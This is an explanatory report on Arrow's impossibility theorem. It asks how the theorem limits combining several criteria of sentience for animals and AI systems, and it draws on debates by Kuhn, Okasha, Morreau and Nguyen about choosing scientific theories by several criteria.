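# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the combining of sentience criteria

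## Arrow's theorem and the problem of combining sentience criteria

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Researchers cannot measure this capacity directly in a crab, a bee or an AI system, so they look for indirect signs, such as the layout of the nervous system, how an animal learns and how it treats a wound. These signs can conflict, so reaching an overall judgement requires a method of combining them. The economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem, a mathematical result about voting, in 1950. It shows that no method of turning several people's rankings of three or more alternatives into one collective ranking can meet every condition on a short list, although each condition looks reasonable by itself. Philosophers have since replaced the voters with criteria and asked whether the theorem also limits what one person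 can conclude from several criteria.

Assessors combine many signs of sentience because no single sign has been validated. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, explain that to check whether a sign tracks consciousness, a researcher would need some cases known to be conscious and others known not to be, and identifying the non-conscious cases already requires a valid sign. Ladak (2021), in *Assessing Sentience in Artificial Entities*, describes lists of 8, 17, 42 and 53 features, most of them drawn up for animals, and adds a list for AI systems. Ladak proposes attributing more sentience to an entity with each additional feature it has, and weighting the features by one's confidence in the theories of consciousness behind them, since no theory is generally accepted. Animal Ethics' *Criteria for recognizing sentience* (2023) groups the signs into behavioural,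 evolutionary and physiological ones.

Different signs of sentience can support opposite conclusions about the same animals. Ladak cites Braithwaite, who concluded in 2010 that fish are sentient, partly because they have nociceptors (nerve cells that detect damage) and respond to painkillers, and Key, who argued in 2016 that fish are not sentient, because they lack a neocortex or anything like one.

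Such disagreement can prevent an overall ranking, as the invented rankings in the table show. An assessor compares three candidates (animal groups or AI systems whose sentience is in question), in this case a snail, a beetle and a worm. The assessor uses three criteria, which are features or tests that bear on sentience: how elaborate the nerve anatomy is, how well the animal learns, and how persistently it tends its wounds. The goal is to rank the three animals by strength of evidence for sentience, not by how much each one feels.

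| Strength of evidence | Nerve anatomy | Learning | Wound-tending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Snail | Beetle | Worm |
| Middle | Beetle | Worm | Snail |
| Weakest | Worm | Snail | Beetle |

Suppose each criterion gets one vote on each pair of animals. The snail beats the beetle by two to one, on nerve anatomy and wound-tending. The beetle beats the worm by two to one, on nerve anatomy and learning. The worm beats the snail by two to one, on learning and wound-tending, so the votes don't produce a consistent ranking. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it for voters in 1785.

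A cycle makes decisions depend on the order of the comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with an argument from the economist Charles Plott. Suppose a regulator can afford to protect only one of the three animals and compares them in stages. If it first compares the snail with the beetle and the beetle with the worm, the snail and the beetle reach the final comparison, and the snail wins. If it first compares the snail with the worm and the beetle with the worm, the worm and the beetle reach the final comparison, and the beetle wins, even though the evidence is the same.

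Real data contain such cycles too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treated performance measures as voters and language models as the options, using a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. These rankings have the same pattern as those in the table above. The measures had nothing to do with sentience, but the formal problem is identical.

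### Arrow's four conditions

Pairwise majority voting is one of many methods, and an assessor might hope to find a better one. Condorcet and his successors had examined particular methods and listed their faults. Arrow instead set out the conditions a good method should meet and asked whether any method meets them all.

His framework needs two definitions. A profile is a complete list of how every criterion ranks the options, so the table of snail, beetle and worm is one profile. An aggregation rule turns each admissible profile into one overall ranking, from strongest to weakest, with ties allowed. A cycle is not a ranking, and a method that sometimes yields a cycle fails the definition on those profiles. (Many presentations list this demand as a separate fifth condition; Arrow built it into the idea of a rule.)

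The rule uses only rankings. Arrow thought it meaningless to add one person's satisfaction to another's, and a similar worry applies to criteria, since it is hard to see how much better learning would make up for a given deficit in nerve anatomy. Where such comparisons are impossible, measuring more finely does not help. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* makes that argument about the values one person weighs in everyday decisions. Assessors who assign comparable numbers to criteria are working outside Arrow's framework, and whether those numbers can be treated as comparable depends on the measurement scales.

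Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle every logically possible profile. Three candidates can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three criteria allow 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed the condition because someone who picks the rule before learning the voters' preferences needs one that works for any preferences. The same reasoning applies to an assessor who fixes the method before the experimental results are in, which is good practice because it stops people from choosing a method to suit the result. It applies less well if some results could never have occurred. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given alternatives in only one way.

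Under weak Pareto, an option that is strictly better on every criterion is strictly better overall. If the snail beats the worm on anatomy, learning and wound-tending, it would be odd to conclude that the evidence for the worm is stronger. But the condition is reliable only when the list of criteria is complete. Ladak describes a robot that plays a recording of "I'm in pain!" when dropped, and suggests capping the judgement for any system whose behaviour comes entirely from a giant lookup table. A lookup-table system might beat a crab on every behavioural criterion and still deserve to rank below it. To keep weak Pareto, an assessor has to include such counter-evidence as a separate criterion.

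Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short, is the condition that the overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria order those two. Whether the evidence is stronger for snails than for worms should depend only on findings about snails and worms, so a new discovery about beetles should make no difference. Many familiar methods break this condition, including the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses four invented candidates, A, B, C and D, with points running from four for first place down to one for last. Nerve anatomy ranks them A, B, C, D, while learning and wound-tending both rank them B, A, C, D. B has 11 points and A has 10. Then anatomists discover that the nerves of C and D are more elaborate than B's, so nerve anatomy now ranks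 them A, C, D, B. B falls to 9 points and A overtakes it, although every criterion orders A and B exactly as before. Gordienko and colleagues found the same instability when they ranked language models by average place. In one subject, adding Llama-2 to a table of 15 models reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In elections, one defence of independence is that methods without it give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. This defence does not apply to criteria, which have no preferences to misreport. But without independence, an assessor who favours a certain outcome could still choose the comparison species to produce it. A drawback of independence is that it bars the assessor from using the number of species ranked between two others as evidence of how far apart they are. If twenty species rank between the snail and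 the worm on learning and none on nerve anatomy, the gap in learning is probably the bigger one.

The last condition, non-dictatorship, is that no single criterion's strict rankings always become the overall ranking. An assessor who let nerve anatomy settle every comparison would have little reason to study learning or wounds. Someone certain that a neocortex is necessary for sentience could accept a dictator, but people who use several criteria because no theory has won general acceptance could not. The word "dictator" suggests more power than the definition requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a committee of three votes by majority, a member who always copies one of the other two is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator. If wound-tending always matched either anatomy or learning, it would be a dictator under majority voting in the same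 harmless sense. This cannot happen with an unrestricted domain, because the rule must also cover profiles where wound-tending disagrees with both.

### The theorem and its proof

Arrow proved that no aggregation rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria (two or more). Equivalently, any rule that meets the first three makes one criterion a dictator.

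One might try to escape by declaring the snail, the beetle and the worm tied whenever the criteria go round in a circle. This fails for a reason that gives some feel for the general result. By independence, the snail and the beetle would have to tie in every profile where anatomy and wound-tending favour the snail and learning favours the beetle. Likewise the beetle and the worm would have to tie wherever anatomy and learning favour the beetle and wound-tending favours the worm. Now let the findings come out differently:

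- nerve anatomy: snail, beetle, worm
- learning: beetle, snail, worm
- wound-tending: snail, worm, beetle

Both patterns are present, so the snail ties with the beetle and the beetle ties with the worm. The snail must therefore tie with the worm. But all three criteria put the snail above the worm, so weak Pareto requires the combined ranking to put it strictly above the worm too.

The general proof allows any rule in place of this one. UC San Diego's lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011) give a version that follows the economist Amartya Sen and leaves out ties for simplicity. Its main idea is the decisive group. A group of criteria is decisive for A over B if the overall ranking puts A above B whenever every criterion in the group does, however the other criteria rank them. By weak Pareto, the group of all criteria is decisive for every pair.

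The first step shows that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over all pairs. Suppose a group is decisive for A over B, and let C be a third option. Unrestricted domain permits a profile in which the group ranks A above B and B above C, while every other criterion ranks B above both A and C and may order A and C either way. A ranks above B overall because the group is decisive, and B ranks above C by weak Pareto, so A ranks above C. Only the group's criteria had to rank A above C, and by independence the overall ranking of A and C depends only on how the criteria rank those two, so the group is decisive for A over C.

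In a mirror-image profile, the group ranks C first, A second and B third, while every other criterion ranks both C and B above A. C ranks above A by weak Pareto and A ranks above B by decisiveness, so C ranks above B, which makes the group decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps extends the group's decisiveness to every ordered pair. In both profiles, all the criteria outside the group rank B above A, so the argument assumes only that the group prevails on A over B when all the others oppose it. A group that prevails against united opposition on a single pair is therefore decisive on every pair.

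The second step shows that any decisive group with more than one criterion contains a smaller decisive group. The proof splits the group into two parts and assigns the ranking A, B, C to the first part, B, C, A to the second, and C, A, B to all criteria outside the group. This is the majority cycle again, with groups in place of single criteria. Both parts put B above C, so B is above C overall because the group is decisive. If A is also above C overall, the first part is decisive on every pair by the first step, since it alone ranks A above C. Otherwise, B is above A overall, because B is above C and A is not. Only the second part ranks B above A, so it is decisive on every pair. Since the number of criteria is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive criterion, which is a dictator.

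Most proofs take this route, according to the social choice theorist Cato. Others look for a pivotal voter, whose change of mind changes the result. Gammie, in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, wrote out Sen's argument in a form that a computer can check. Yamamoto, Wang and Galvão de Almeida (2026), in *A full formal representation of Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, derived the result in formal logic without decisive groups or pivotal voters. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but whether the theorem's conditions fit any particular use, including combining sentience criteria, remains open.

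### How often the trouble arises

A rule can work well on nearly every profile an assessor will meet without contradicting the theorem. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) restate the theorem in terms of cycles. If a method compares every pair of options and meets the four conditions, but its result need not always be a proper ranking, then at least one profile produces a cycle. They also prove that some profile produces a cycle through all the options, so no option ranks first or last.

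The problem may arise on only a few profiles. With three criteria, three candidates and no ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and majority voting gives a cycle on 12 of them, or about 6 per cent. If all profiles are equally likely, cycles become more common as the number of voters and options grows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much less common.

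Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent order on 93.65 per cent of 198,702 profiles in their data on language models, against 66.64 per cent for random profiles of matching size. The rate depended heavily on what the measures had in common. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent order, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so 80.84 per cent of the time. Sentience criteria probably resemble the mixed set more than the uniform one, since Ladak and others choose features to suit a range of rival theories. This is a guess by analogy, because nobody has counted cycles among sentience criteria.

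Before using majority voting, an assessor can check a condition that Sen found in 1966 to be sufficient for avoiding cycles. With an odd number of criteria and no ties, majority voting yields a proper ranking if every set of three options includes one that no criterion ranks first, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks last. The invented table fails this condition because each animal comes first once, second once and last once. If no criterion had ranked the worm first among the three, no cycle could have arisen. A rule that accepts only profiles meeting Sen's condition gives up unrestricted domain but can satisfy Arrow's other requirements.

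If the check fails, Gordienko and colleagues recommend applying majority voting anyway to see whether a cycle appears. If one does, they look for one option that beats all the others. If there is none, they look for the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it. For the snail, the beetle and the worm, that group is all three, so the procedure eliminates none of them.

### Why two options are easier

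Arrow's impossibility does not arise with only two options. If the assessor compares just the snail and the beetle, either a majority of criteria favours one of them or the two tie, and each result is a ranking. There can be no cycle without a third option. Independence holds because no third option could affect the comparison, and weak Pareto holds because a unanimous preference is also a majority. With three or more criteria, none is a dictator, because the others can form a majority against it. Comparing candidates two at a time does not extend this solution to three candidates, because that is how the cycle arose.

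Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and responds to a changed vote in the right direction, breaking a tie if there was one. Someone assessing sentience may have reason to reject both equality conditions. If one criterion is much better evidence than the rest, giving them all equal votes wastes information. And if neglecting a sentient animal is a worse mistake than protecting an insentient one, the assessor might presume sentience unless a large majority of criteria count against it, much as courts presume innocence. Neither change conflicts with Arrow's conditions when there are two options, provided that no criterion outweighs all the others combined.

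Majority voting on a yes-or-no question can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. Condorcet showed that if voters are equally reliable, are each right more often than not, and err independently, then a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If three criteria were each right 70 per cent of the time (an invented figure), their majority would be right 78 per cent of the time. For sentience criteria, the assumptions about independence and reliability are both doubtful. A sophisticated nervous system and a talent for learning tend to occur together, so errors on the two may coincide. Nobody can check how reliable the criteria are because, as Browning and Veit explain, that would require cases in which the right answer is already known.

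### Ranking candidates and ranking hypotheses

The examples so far used criteria to rank candidates by strength of evidence, which leaves open whether even the top candidate is sentient. An assessor can instead use different kinds of evidence to rank hypotheses about a single candidate. A crab that rubs an injured claw may be in pain, may have only experiences that feel neither good nor bad, or may have no experiences at all. Anatomical studies, learning experiments and observations of wound-tending could each give a different ranking of these three hypotheses by plausibility, and the rankings could disagree in the same circular way as those of the snail, the beetle and the worm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice notes that the theorem applies to both kinds of ranking.

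In this second use, the number of options depends on how finely the assessor divides the possibilities. "Sentient" and "not sentient" are two hypotheses, and majority voting can rank them. If the assessor splits "not sentient" into a crab with only neutral experiences and a crab with no experiences, there are three hypotheses, and Arrow's theorem applies if its other conditions hold. The aggregation rule must then also rank the two ways of not being sentient, even though the split adds no evidence about crabs.

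Philosophers and others have applied the theorem to several such cases. May applied it in 1954 to conflicting considerations within one person's mind, and *Voting Systems for Environmental Decisions* raises the same problem for conservation managers who choose by criteria with no common measure. Jacob Stegenga applied it to combining different kinds of scientific evidence. There seems to be no published application to sentience. The two Stanford Encyclopedia entries list none, and searches of the web and of research databases up to December 2026 found none. The applications to sentience here, including the snail, the beetle and the worm, are therefore this report's own. Their nearest model is the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2011 argument about how scientists choose between rival theories.

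## Choosing between Ptolemy and Copernicus by several criteria

By the end of the sixteenth century, astronomers could choose Ptolemy's second-century system, which put a motionless Earth at the centre, or Copernicus's system of 1543, which put the Sun there and made the Earth one of its planets. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1977) used this case to show what happens when scientists judge theories by several criteria at once. He listed five criteria. An accurate theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories. A theory with broad scope explains much more than the observations that prompted it. A simple theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected, and a fruitful theory leads to new findings.

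These criteria did not all favour the same system. The two were about equally accurate until Kepler drastically revised Copernicus's version, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in explaining the broad features of planetary motion, such as the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards. For these he needed one circle per planet, while Ptolemy needed two. Calculating where a planet would be at a given time took about as much work in either system.

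Kuhn concluded that two scientists can accept the same five criteria and rationally choose different theories. Gaertner (2018) explains in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* that the scientists may interpret a criterion such as simplicity differently, or they may agree on what it means but give it different weights. Kuhn therefore denied that there is one neutral algorithm for theory choice. Such an algorithm would be an aggregation rule whose options are theories.

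Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, shows how much can depend on the weights. He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades both theories on three of the criteria:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

His method compares the middle grades first, and here both are "good". It then compares the remaining grades and ranks Ptolemy, whose grades lie closer together, above Copernicus. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus wins. The astronomical evidence doesn't determine whether simplicity should count once or twice.

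Weights matter only when criteria conflict. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* describes Newton's physics as better than its Cartesian rival in every respect, so scientists with very different priorities could all prefer it.

### Okasha's argument that no rule is acceptable

The philosopher of science Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that "no algorithm" can mean two things. Kuhn meant that many rules are acceptable and nothing singles out the right one. It could also mean that no rule meets minimal standards, which is incompatible with Kuhn's claim. If many rules are acceptable, philosophers can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or accept that rational scientists may use different ones, but neither response helps if no rule is acceptable.

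Okasha argued that Arrow's theorem supports the more pessimistic claim. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Ambiguous criteria are no obstacle, because one can split them. Simplicity, for example, becomes two criteria, the number of circles and the labour of calculation, and the only remaining problem is how to combine them with the rest. It is harder to rank theories by scope, because if neither of two theories implies everything the other does, it may be impossible to say which is broader. Okasha regarded complete rankings as a reasonable idealisation, and noted that Arrow's theorem still applies if one treats such theories as tied.

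Okasha then defended each of Arrow's conditions for theories. He defended unrestricted domain on the grounds that a rule should give an answer however the theories turn out to compare. He allowed an exception if every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, because the accuracy ranking would then always be the reverse of the simplicity ranking, and many profiles could never occur. But he doubted that such trade-offs always hold, and doubted that they would exclude the profiles that cause the trouble. Majority voting supports his view. If accuracy and simplicity always gave opposite rankings, their votes would cancel, and a third criterion, such as scope, would decide every comparison. This would remove the cycles but make scope a dictator.

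Weak Pareto seemed undeniable to him, since nobody would prefer a theory that is worse in every respect. Non-dictatorship follows from the assumption that all the criteria are relevant. If simplicity were a dictator, no advantage in accuracy, scope or anything else could justify choosing the less simple of two theories.

Suppose that one theory is simpler and broader in scope while another is more accurate. Okasha held that only these facts bear on the choice between them, so the verdict should stay the same whatever scientists learn about a third theory, as independence requires. Gaertner reports that the philosopher Davide Rizza disagreed, arguing that Arrow's theorem loses its relevance once a rule may take account of which theories lie between two others. Such a rule would use the information about distance that independence excludes.

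Anyone who accepts all four conditions must conclude that no acceptable rule exists for choosing among three or more theories. This result doesn't cover many of Kuhn's own examples, which are choices between two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But Okasha pointed out that much of science involves more than two options. Climate researchers compare many models, and a correlation between two variables has at least three possible explanations, because either may cause the other or something else may cause both. Astronomers also had a third option in Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circled a stationary Earth and the other planets circled the Sun.

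### Letting accuracy decide, or only picking a winner

An empiricist might reply that accuracy ought to be a dictator. Okasha cites the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who argued in 1993 that accuracy is valuable in itself and the other criteria are valuable only as signs of it. Other criteria could still break ties between equally accurate theories. A rule that ranks theories by accuracy, then breaks ties by a second criterion and any remaining ties by a third, meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship.

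Someone still has to choose the order in which the criteria break ties, and that order can change the result. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems were about equally accurate before Kepler, so an astronomer who considered consistency next would have chosen Ptolemy's, and one who considered the number of circles next would have chosen Copernicus's. Okasha saw no clear basis for settling the order when there are more than two criteria.

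He thought errors in the data were the more important problem. Suppose ten measurements lie close to a straight line but not exactly on it, because the instruments are imperfect. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points, so if accuracy is a dictator, the curve ranks above the line. But the curve fits the errors as well as the underlying pattern, so it will probably predict the next measurement badly. Even someone who cares only about accurate prediction therefore has reason to give simplicity some weight. The objection does not apply to every criterion that could be made dictator. Gaertner mentions the philosopher Marcel Weber, who would choose fruitfulness.

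Scientists often need only the best theory, not a complete ranking, so a rule could avoid ranking and just name the best theory or theories in any set. Okasha considered this unpromising, because results like Arrow's return once the rule's choices have to meet some reasonable consistency requirements. One such requirement is that a theory among the best of three should still be among the best after one of the others is removed. When three theories form a majority cycle, a rule might declare all three joint best. If one is then removed, one of the remaining two ranks above the other on a majority of the criteria. If the rule follows that majority, the lower-ranked theory is no longer among the best, although nothing about it has changed.

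The escape that Okasha favoured was to feed the rule richer measurements than rankings, although Stegenga (2015) argued that this cannot rescue theory choice.

### Criteria that could not have ranked differently

The philosopher Michael Morreau objected to unrestricted domain because he saw no point in requiring a rule to handle profiles that cannot arise. A voter who prefers one party to another could have had the opposite preference. But if Copernicus's system needs one circle per planet and Ptolemy's needs two, no discovery could have reversed their ranking by number of circles, because a system with a different number would be a different theory. Morreau calls a criterion "rigid" if it could not have ranked the given options differently. This report uses the word "fixed" instead. Accuracy is not fixed, because the observations could have favoured either theory.

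In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) built a small model called Toy Science to show how many profiles this excludes. It starts from three possible worlds, u, v and w, which are complete ways things might be. A theory is a set of the worlds it allows. The theory {u} is true only if the world is exactly like u, while {u, v} is true if the world is like either u or v. There are seven theories, one for each way to select one or more of the three worlds.

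The three worlds sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with six more worlds along its edges, and the distance between two worlds represents how much they differ. A body of data, like a theory, is a set of worlds, but it can include any of the nine. A theory fits the data better when the distance between its worlds and the data's worlds, measured between the closest pair, is smaller. If the data consist of v alone, the four theories that allow v fit perfectly and the other three fit less well, all by the same amount. A theory is as simple as the simplest world it allows. World w is more complex than u and v, so {w} is the least simple theory and the other six are equally simple.

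Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed. With two criteria, unrestricted domain therefore requires a rule to handle 47,293 × 47,293 = 2,236,627,849 profiles. But simplicity ranks these theories in only one way, and the ranking by fit depends on the data. Nine worlds give 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible bodies of data, so at most 511 profiles can arise. Only 13 of these are distinct. A theory fits as well as the closest of its worlds, so the order of u, v and w by distance from the data determines the order of all seven theories, and three worlds can be ordered in 13 ways with ties allowed.

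Fit is not a fixed criterion, but it is also restricted in this model. The theory {u, v} allows everything that {u} allows, so it can never fit worse than {u}. Real science has many such pairs. For example, every straight line is also a parabola whose x² coefficient is zero, so the best-fitting parabola always fits at least as well as the best-fitting line. Morreau concluded that Arrow's theorem does not limit theory choice in Toy Science, and he doubted that it does in real science.

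### Rich domains

But scientists may want to use one rule for many sets of theories. Simplicity could then favour the first theory listed in one set and the last in another, even though each theory's simplicity never changes. Morreau proved that a limit much like Arrow's applies again when the sets vary in this way.

He calls a domain rich if every possible pattern of rankings for three items occurs somewhere in it, for some three of the options. His example has twelve theories in four groups of three. In the first group, all three theories are equally simple. In the second, two tie for simplest. In the third, one is simplest and the other two tie. In the fourth, all three differ in simplicity. Depending on the data, the theories in any group can rank by fit in any of the 13 possible ways. So every combination of a simplicity ranking and a fit ranking occurs for some three theories, even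 though the simplicity ranking of the twelve theories never changes.

On a rich domain, no rule for combining a finite number of criteria satisfies weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and neutrality. Neutrality means that if the criteria order one pair of theories exactly as they order another, the rule must rank both pairs the same way. This is stronger than independence, which requires consistency only for a single pair. The stronger condition is needed because proofs of Arrow's theorem repeatedly rearrange the same three options, which is impossible when the criteria are fixed. Neutrality lets the proof use three other options that are already in the required order.

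A scientist could reject neutrality. Morreau saw no reason for the balance between fit and simplicity to be the same in ecology as in physics. Within one field, though, choosing on principle seems to involve treating similar cases alike. Morreau left open whether the theories of any real science form a rich domain.

### Okasha's reply and Nguyen's answer

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, admitted that he had overlooked fixed criteria and called the point a "well-taken criticism", but he had some doubts about how far it extends. The philosopher David Hull had argued that a scientific theory is a lineage of ideas, united by historical descent rather than fixed content. On that view, Copernicus's theory could have developed quite differently and remained the same theory, although Okasha did not know whether it could have become less simple than Ptolemy's. Others,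 such as Elliott Sober, think appeals to simplicity rest on background assumptions about the world, which might have been different. Okasha still largely shared Morreau's intuition.

Okasha did not accept that this removes the threat, because many domains smaller than the unrestricted one lead to the same impossibility. Excluding all ties, for example, does not avoid it, because the proof by decisive groups uses only profiles without ties. He asked whether any rule can meet Arrow's other conditions when one criterion's ranking is fixed and another can rank the theories in any way. He did not know, and Morreau had not shown that such a rule exists. The economist John Weymark had sent Okasha a partial answer. For two criteria without ties, such a rule exists, but among any three theories there is at least one pair that a single criterion always decides.

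Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, showed that a rule exists whenever one criterion is fixed, provided that this criterion does not rank all the options equal. This already followed from a theorem Sakai and Shimoji published in 2006. The proof of Arrow's theorem fails in this case because it extends a group's power from one pair of options to another using profiles in which all the criteria agree that, say, B is better than C. If a fixed criterion always puts C above B, no such profile exists and the power cannot spread in that way.

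Such a rule is easy to build for the three astronomical systems. Suppose simplicity always ranks Copernicus first, Tycho second and Ptolemy third, while accuracy may rank them in any order. The rule puts Copernicus and Tycho above Ptolemy whatever the observations are, and uses accuracy to order Copernicus and Tycho.

This rule always gives a proper ranking. It meets weak Pareto, because a theory that is both simpler and more accurate than another always ranks higher. It meets independence, because Ptolemy's standing does not affect the order of the other two. Simplicity is not a dictator, because Tycho beats Copernicus when Tycho is more accurate, and neither is accuracy, because Ptolemy comes last even when it fits the observations best.

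The last feature is hard to defend, because the rule would rank Ptolemy last even if every planet appeared exactly where his tables put it and both rivals were badly wrong. Nguyen proved that some such defect is unavoidable. A criterion settles a pair of options if its strict ranking of that pair always becomes the overall ranking. If no criterion has ties and a rule meets weak Pareto and independence, then among any three options, either the fixed criterion settles at least one pair or some other criterion settles all three pairs. So if the rule also has no dictator, the fixed criterion must settle at least one pair.

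Nguyen's long proof covers any number of criteria, but a short argument is enough for simplicity and accuracy alone. The simplicity ranking never changes, so by independence the overall order of any two theories depends only on which is more accurate. If one theory is both simpler and more accurate, it ranks higher by weak Pareto. If one is simpler and the other more accurate, either may rank higher or they may tie. If the simpler one ranks higher in this case too, simplicity alone determines the order of that pair. Suppose this is true of none of the three pairs.

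- Could Copernicus and Tycho tie when Tycho is more accurate? Let accuracy rank Tycho first, Ptolemy second and Copernicus third. Tycho beats Ptolemy on both criteria. If Copernicus tied with Tycho, Copernicus would also beat Ptolemy, despite being less accurate. Simplicity would then settle that pair, which the supposition excludes. So Tycho must beat Copernicus.
- Could Tycho and Ptolemy tie when Ptolemy is more accurate? Let accuracy rank Ptolemy first, Copernicus second and Tycho third. Copernicus beats Tycho on both criteria. A tie between Tycho and Ptolemy would again put Copernicus above Ptolemy, despite being less accurate. So Ptolemy must beat Tycho.
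- Finally, let accuracy rank Ptolemy first, Tycho second and Copernicus third. Ptolemy beats Tycho and Tycho beats Copernicus, so Ptolemy beats Copernicus.

Accuracy therefore settles all three pairs, and with only three theories that makes it a dictator.

Nguyen suggested that an empiricist could find such a rule useful. Simplicity would divide the theories into broad groups, with the overcomplicated ones at the bottom, and fit with the data would decide the order within each group. Theories that merely fit the errors in the data would stay low in the ranking. But someone has to draw the boundary before seeing the data, and it cannot move afterwards. If the correct theory were in the bottom group, no amount of evidence could bring it to the top. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* regards Morreau and Nguyen as having answered the threat to rational theory choice. They showed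 that acceptable rules are possible in Arrow's sense, but a scientist could reasonably find every one of them too insensitive to evidence.

### Is anatomy a fixed criterion?

This application to sentience is again the report's own. Nerve anatomy is the closest counterpart to simplicity. An animal with a beetle's nervous system would arguably not be a snail. If so, the anatomical ranking of snail, beetle and worm could not have been different, and a rule for combining criteria need not handle profiles that reverse it. Learning and wound-tending look more like accuracy, because the experiments could have come out either way. The case for treating a criterion's ranking as fixed may be even stronger for AI systems, since a system with a different architecture is arguably a different system.

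Hull's point about descent counts against treating anatomy as fixed in Morreau's sense, and it is more persuasive for animals than for theories. Biologists commonly group animals into species by ancestry, and lineages gain and lose organs over time. A snail lineage with a much reduced nervous system would still be a snail lineage. Anatomy may therefore be stable without being fixed.

A more serious difficulty is that a fact can be fixed without being known. Anyone who understands Copernicus's theory can count its circles, but comparing three nervous systems takes dissection, microscopy and argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow required a wide domain because the inputs were unknown. Until anatomists finish their work, an assessor has to allow for all 13 rankings of the three animals, even if only one was ever possible. Morreau accepts this reasoning for accuracy,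 agreeing that scientists should ideally choose the rule before the data arrive, and the same reasoning applies equally to anatomy.

The timing of the research therefore matters. If the anatomical work is complete but the experiments on learning and wound-tending have not begun, the assessor needs a rule for 13 × 13 = 169 profiles instead of 2,197. Nguyen describes a similar case in which the planner who designs the voting rule is also a voter and already knows her own preferences.

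The smaller domain does not make cycles less common under majority voting. If anatomy always ranks the snail first, the beetle second and the worm third, the other two criteria can rank the animals in 6 × 6 = 36 combinations without ties. Two of these produce a cycle, which is about 6 per cent, the same share as when anatomy could vary. The assessor would need a rule like the one for the astronomers, with the same kind of defect.

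An invented example with four animals shows what this means in practice. Suppose anatomy always ranks them crab, snail, beetle, worm. A rule could put the crab and the snail above the beetle and the worm, let learning order the crab and the snail, and let wound-tending order the beetle and the worm. This satisfies Arrow's conditions apart from unrestricted domain, and each of the three criteria settles at least one pair. (Nguyen proved that this is possible in general given enough options. His construction uses five options for three criteria, but four are enough here.)

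This rule ranks the snail first, the worm second and the beetle third in the first invented table, where beetles were the best learners, worms tended their wounds most persistently, and majority voting produced a cycle. An experiment showing that beetles learn far better than crabs would not change the ranking, and neither would research on how snails treat their wounds. Few people who study sentience would accept a rule that is unaffected by such findings.

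Choosing the rule after the anatomy is known also lets the assessor manipulate the result. Someone who wanted to protect beetles could draw the boundary below the beetle instead of above it. Possible errors are another reason for a wide domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes the inputs to see whether possible mistakes would affect the result. If anatomists might have ranked the beetle and the snail in the wrong order, the assessor needs to know what result the rule would give with the two reversed.

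Another common reason for considering many profiles gives less support to a wide domain. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that, even when the actual preferences are known, justifying a decision requires asking what it would have been if the preferences had been different. An assessor could likewise ask whether the verdict on beetles would have changed if they had failed every learning test. But if the anatomy could not have been different, there is no alternative anatomy to ask about, and this test of the rule needs only the profiles that Morreau allows.

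Boyer-Kassem defends a wide domain on practical grounds. Scientists want one rule that works for different theories, criteria and people, and it would be odd to tell them to change rules whenever a fixed criterion is involved. A government that reviews crabs one year and insects the next has a similar reason to keep one rule. If it reviews many animal groups, every pattern of anatomy, learning and wound-tending might occur among some three of them, which would make the domain rich. If the government also wanted to treat all pairs of animals alike, Morreau's theorem would apply and one criterion would have to be a dictator.

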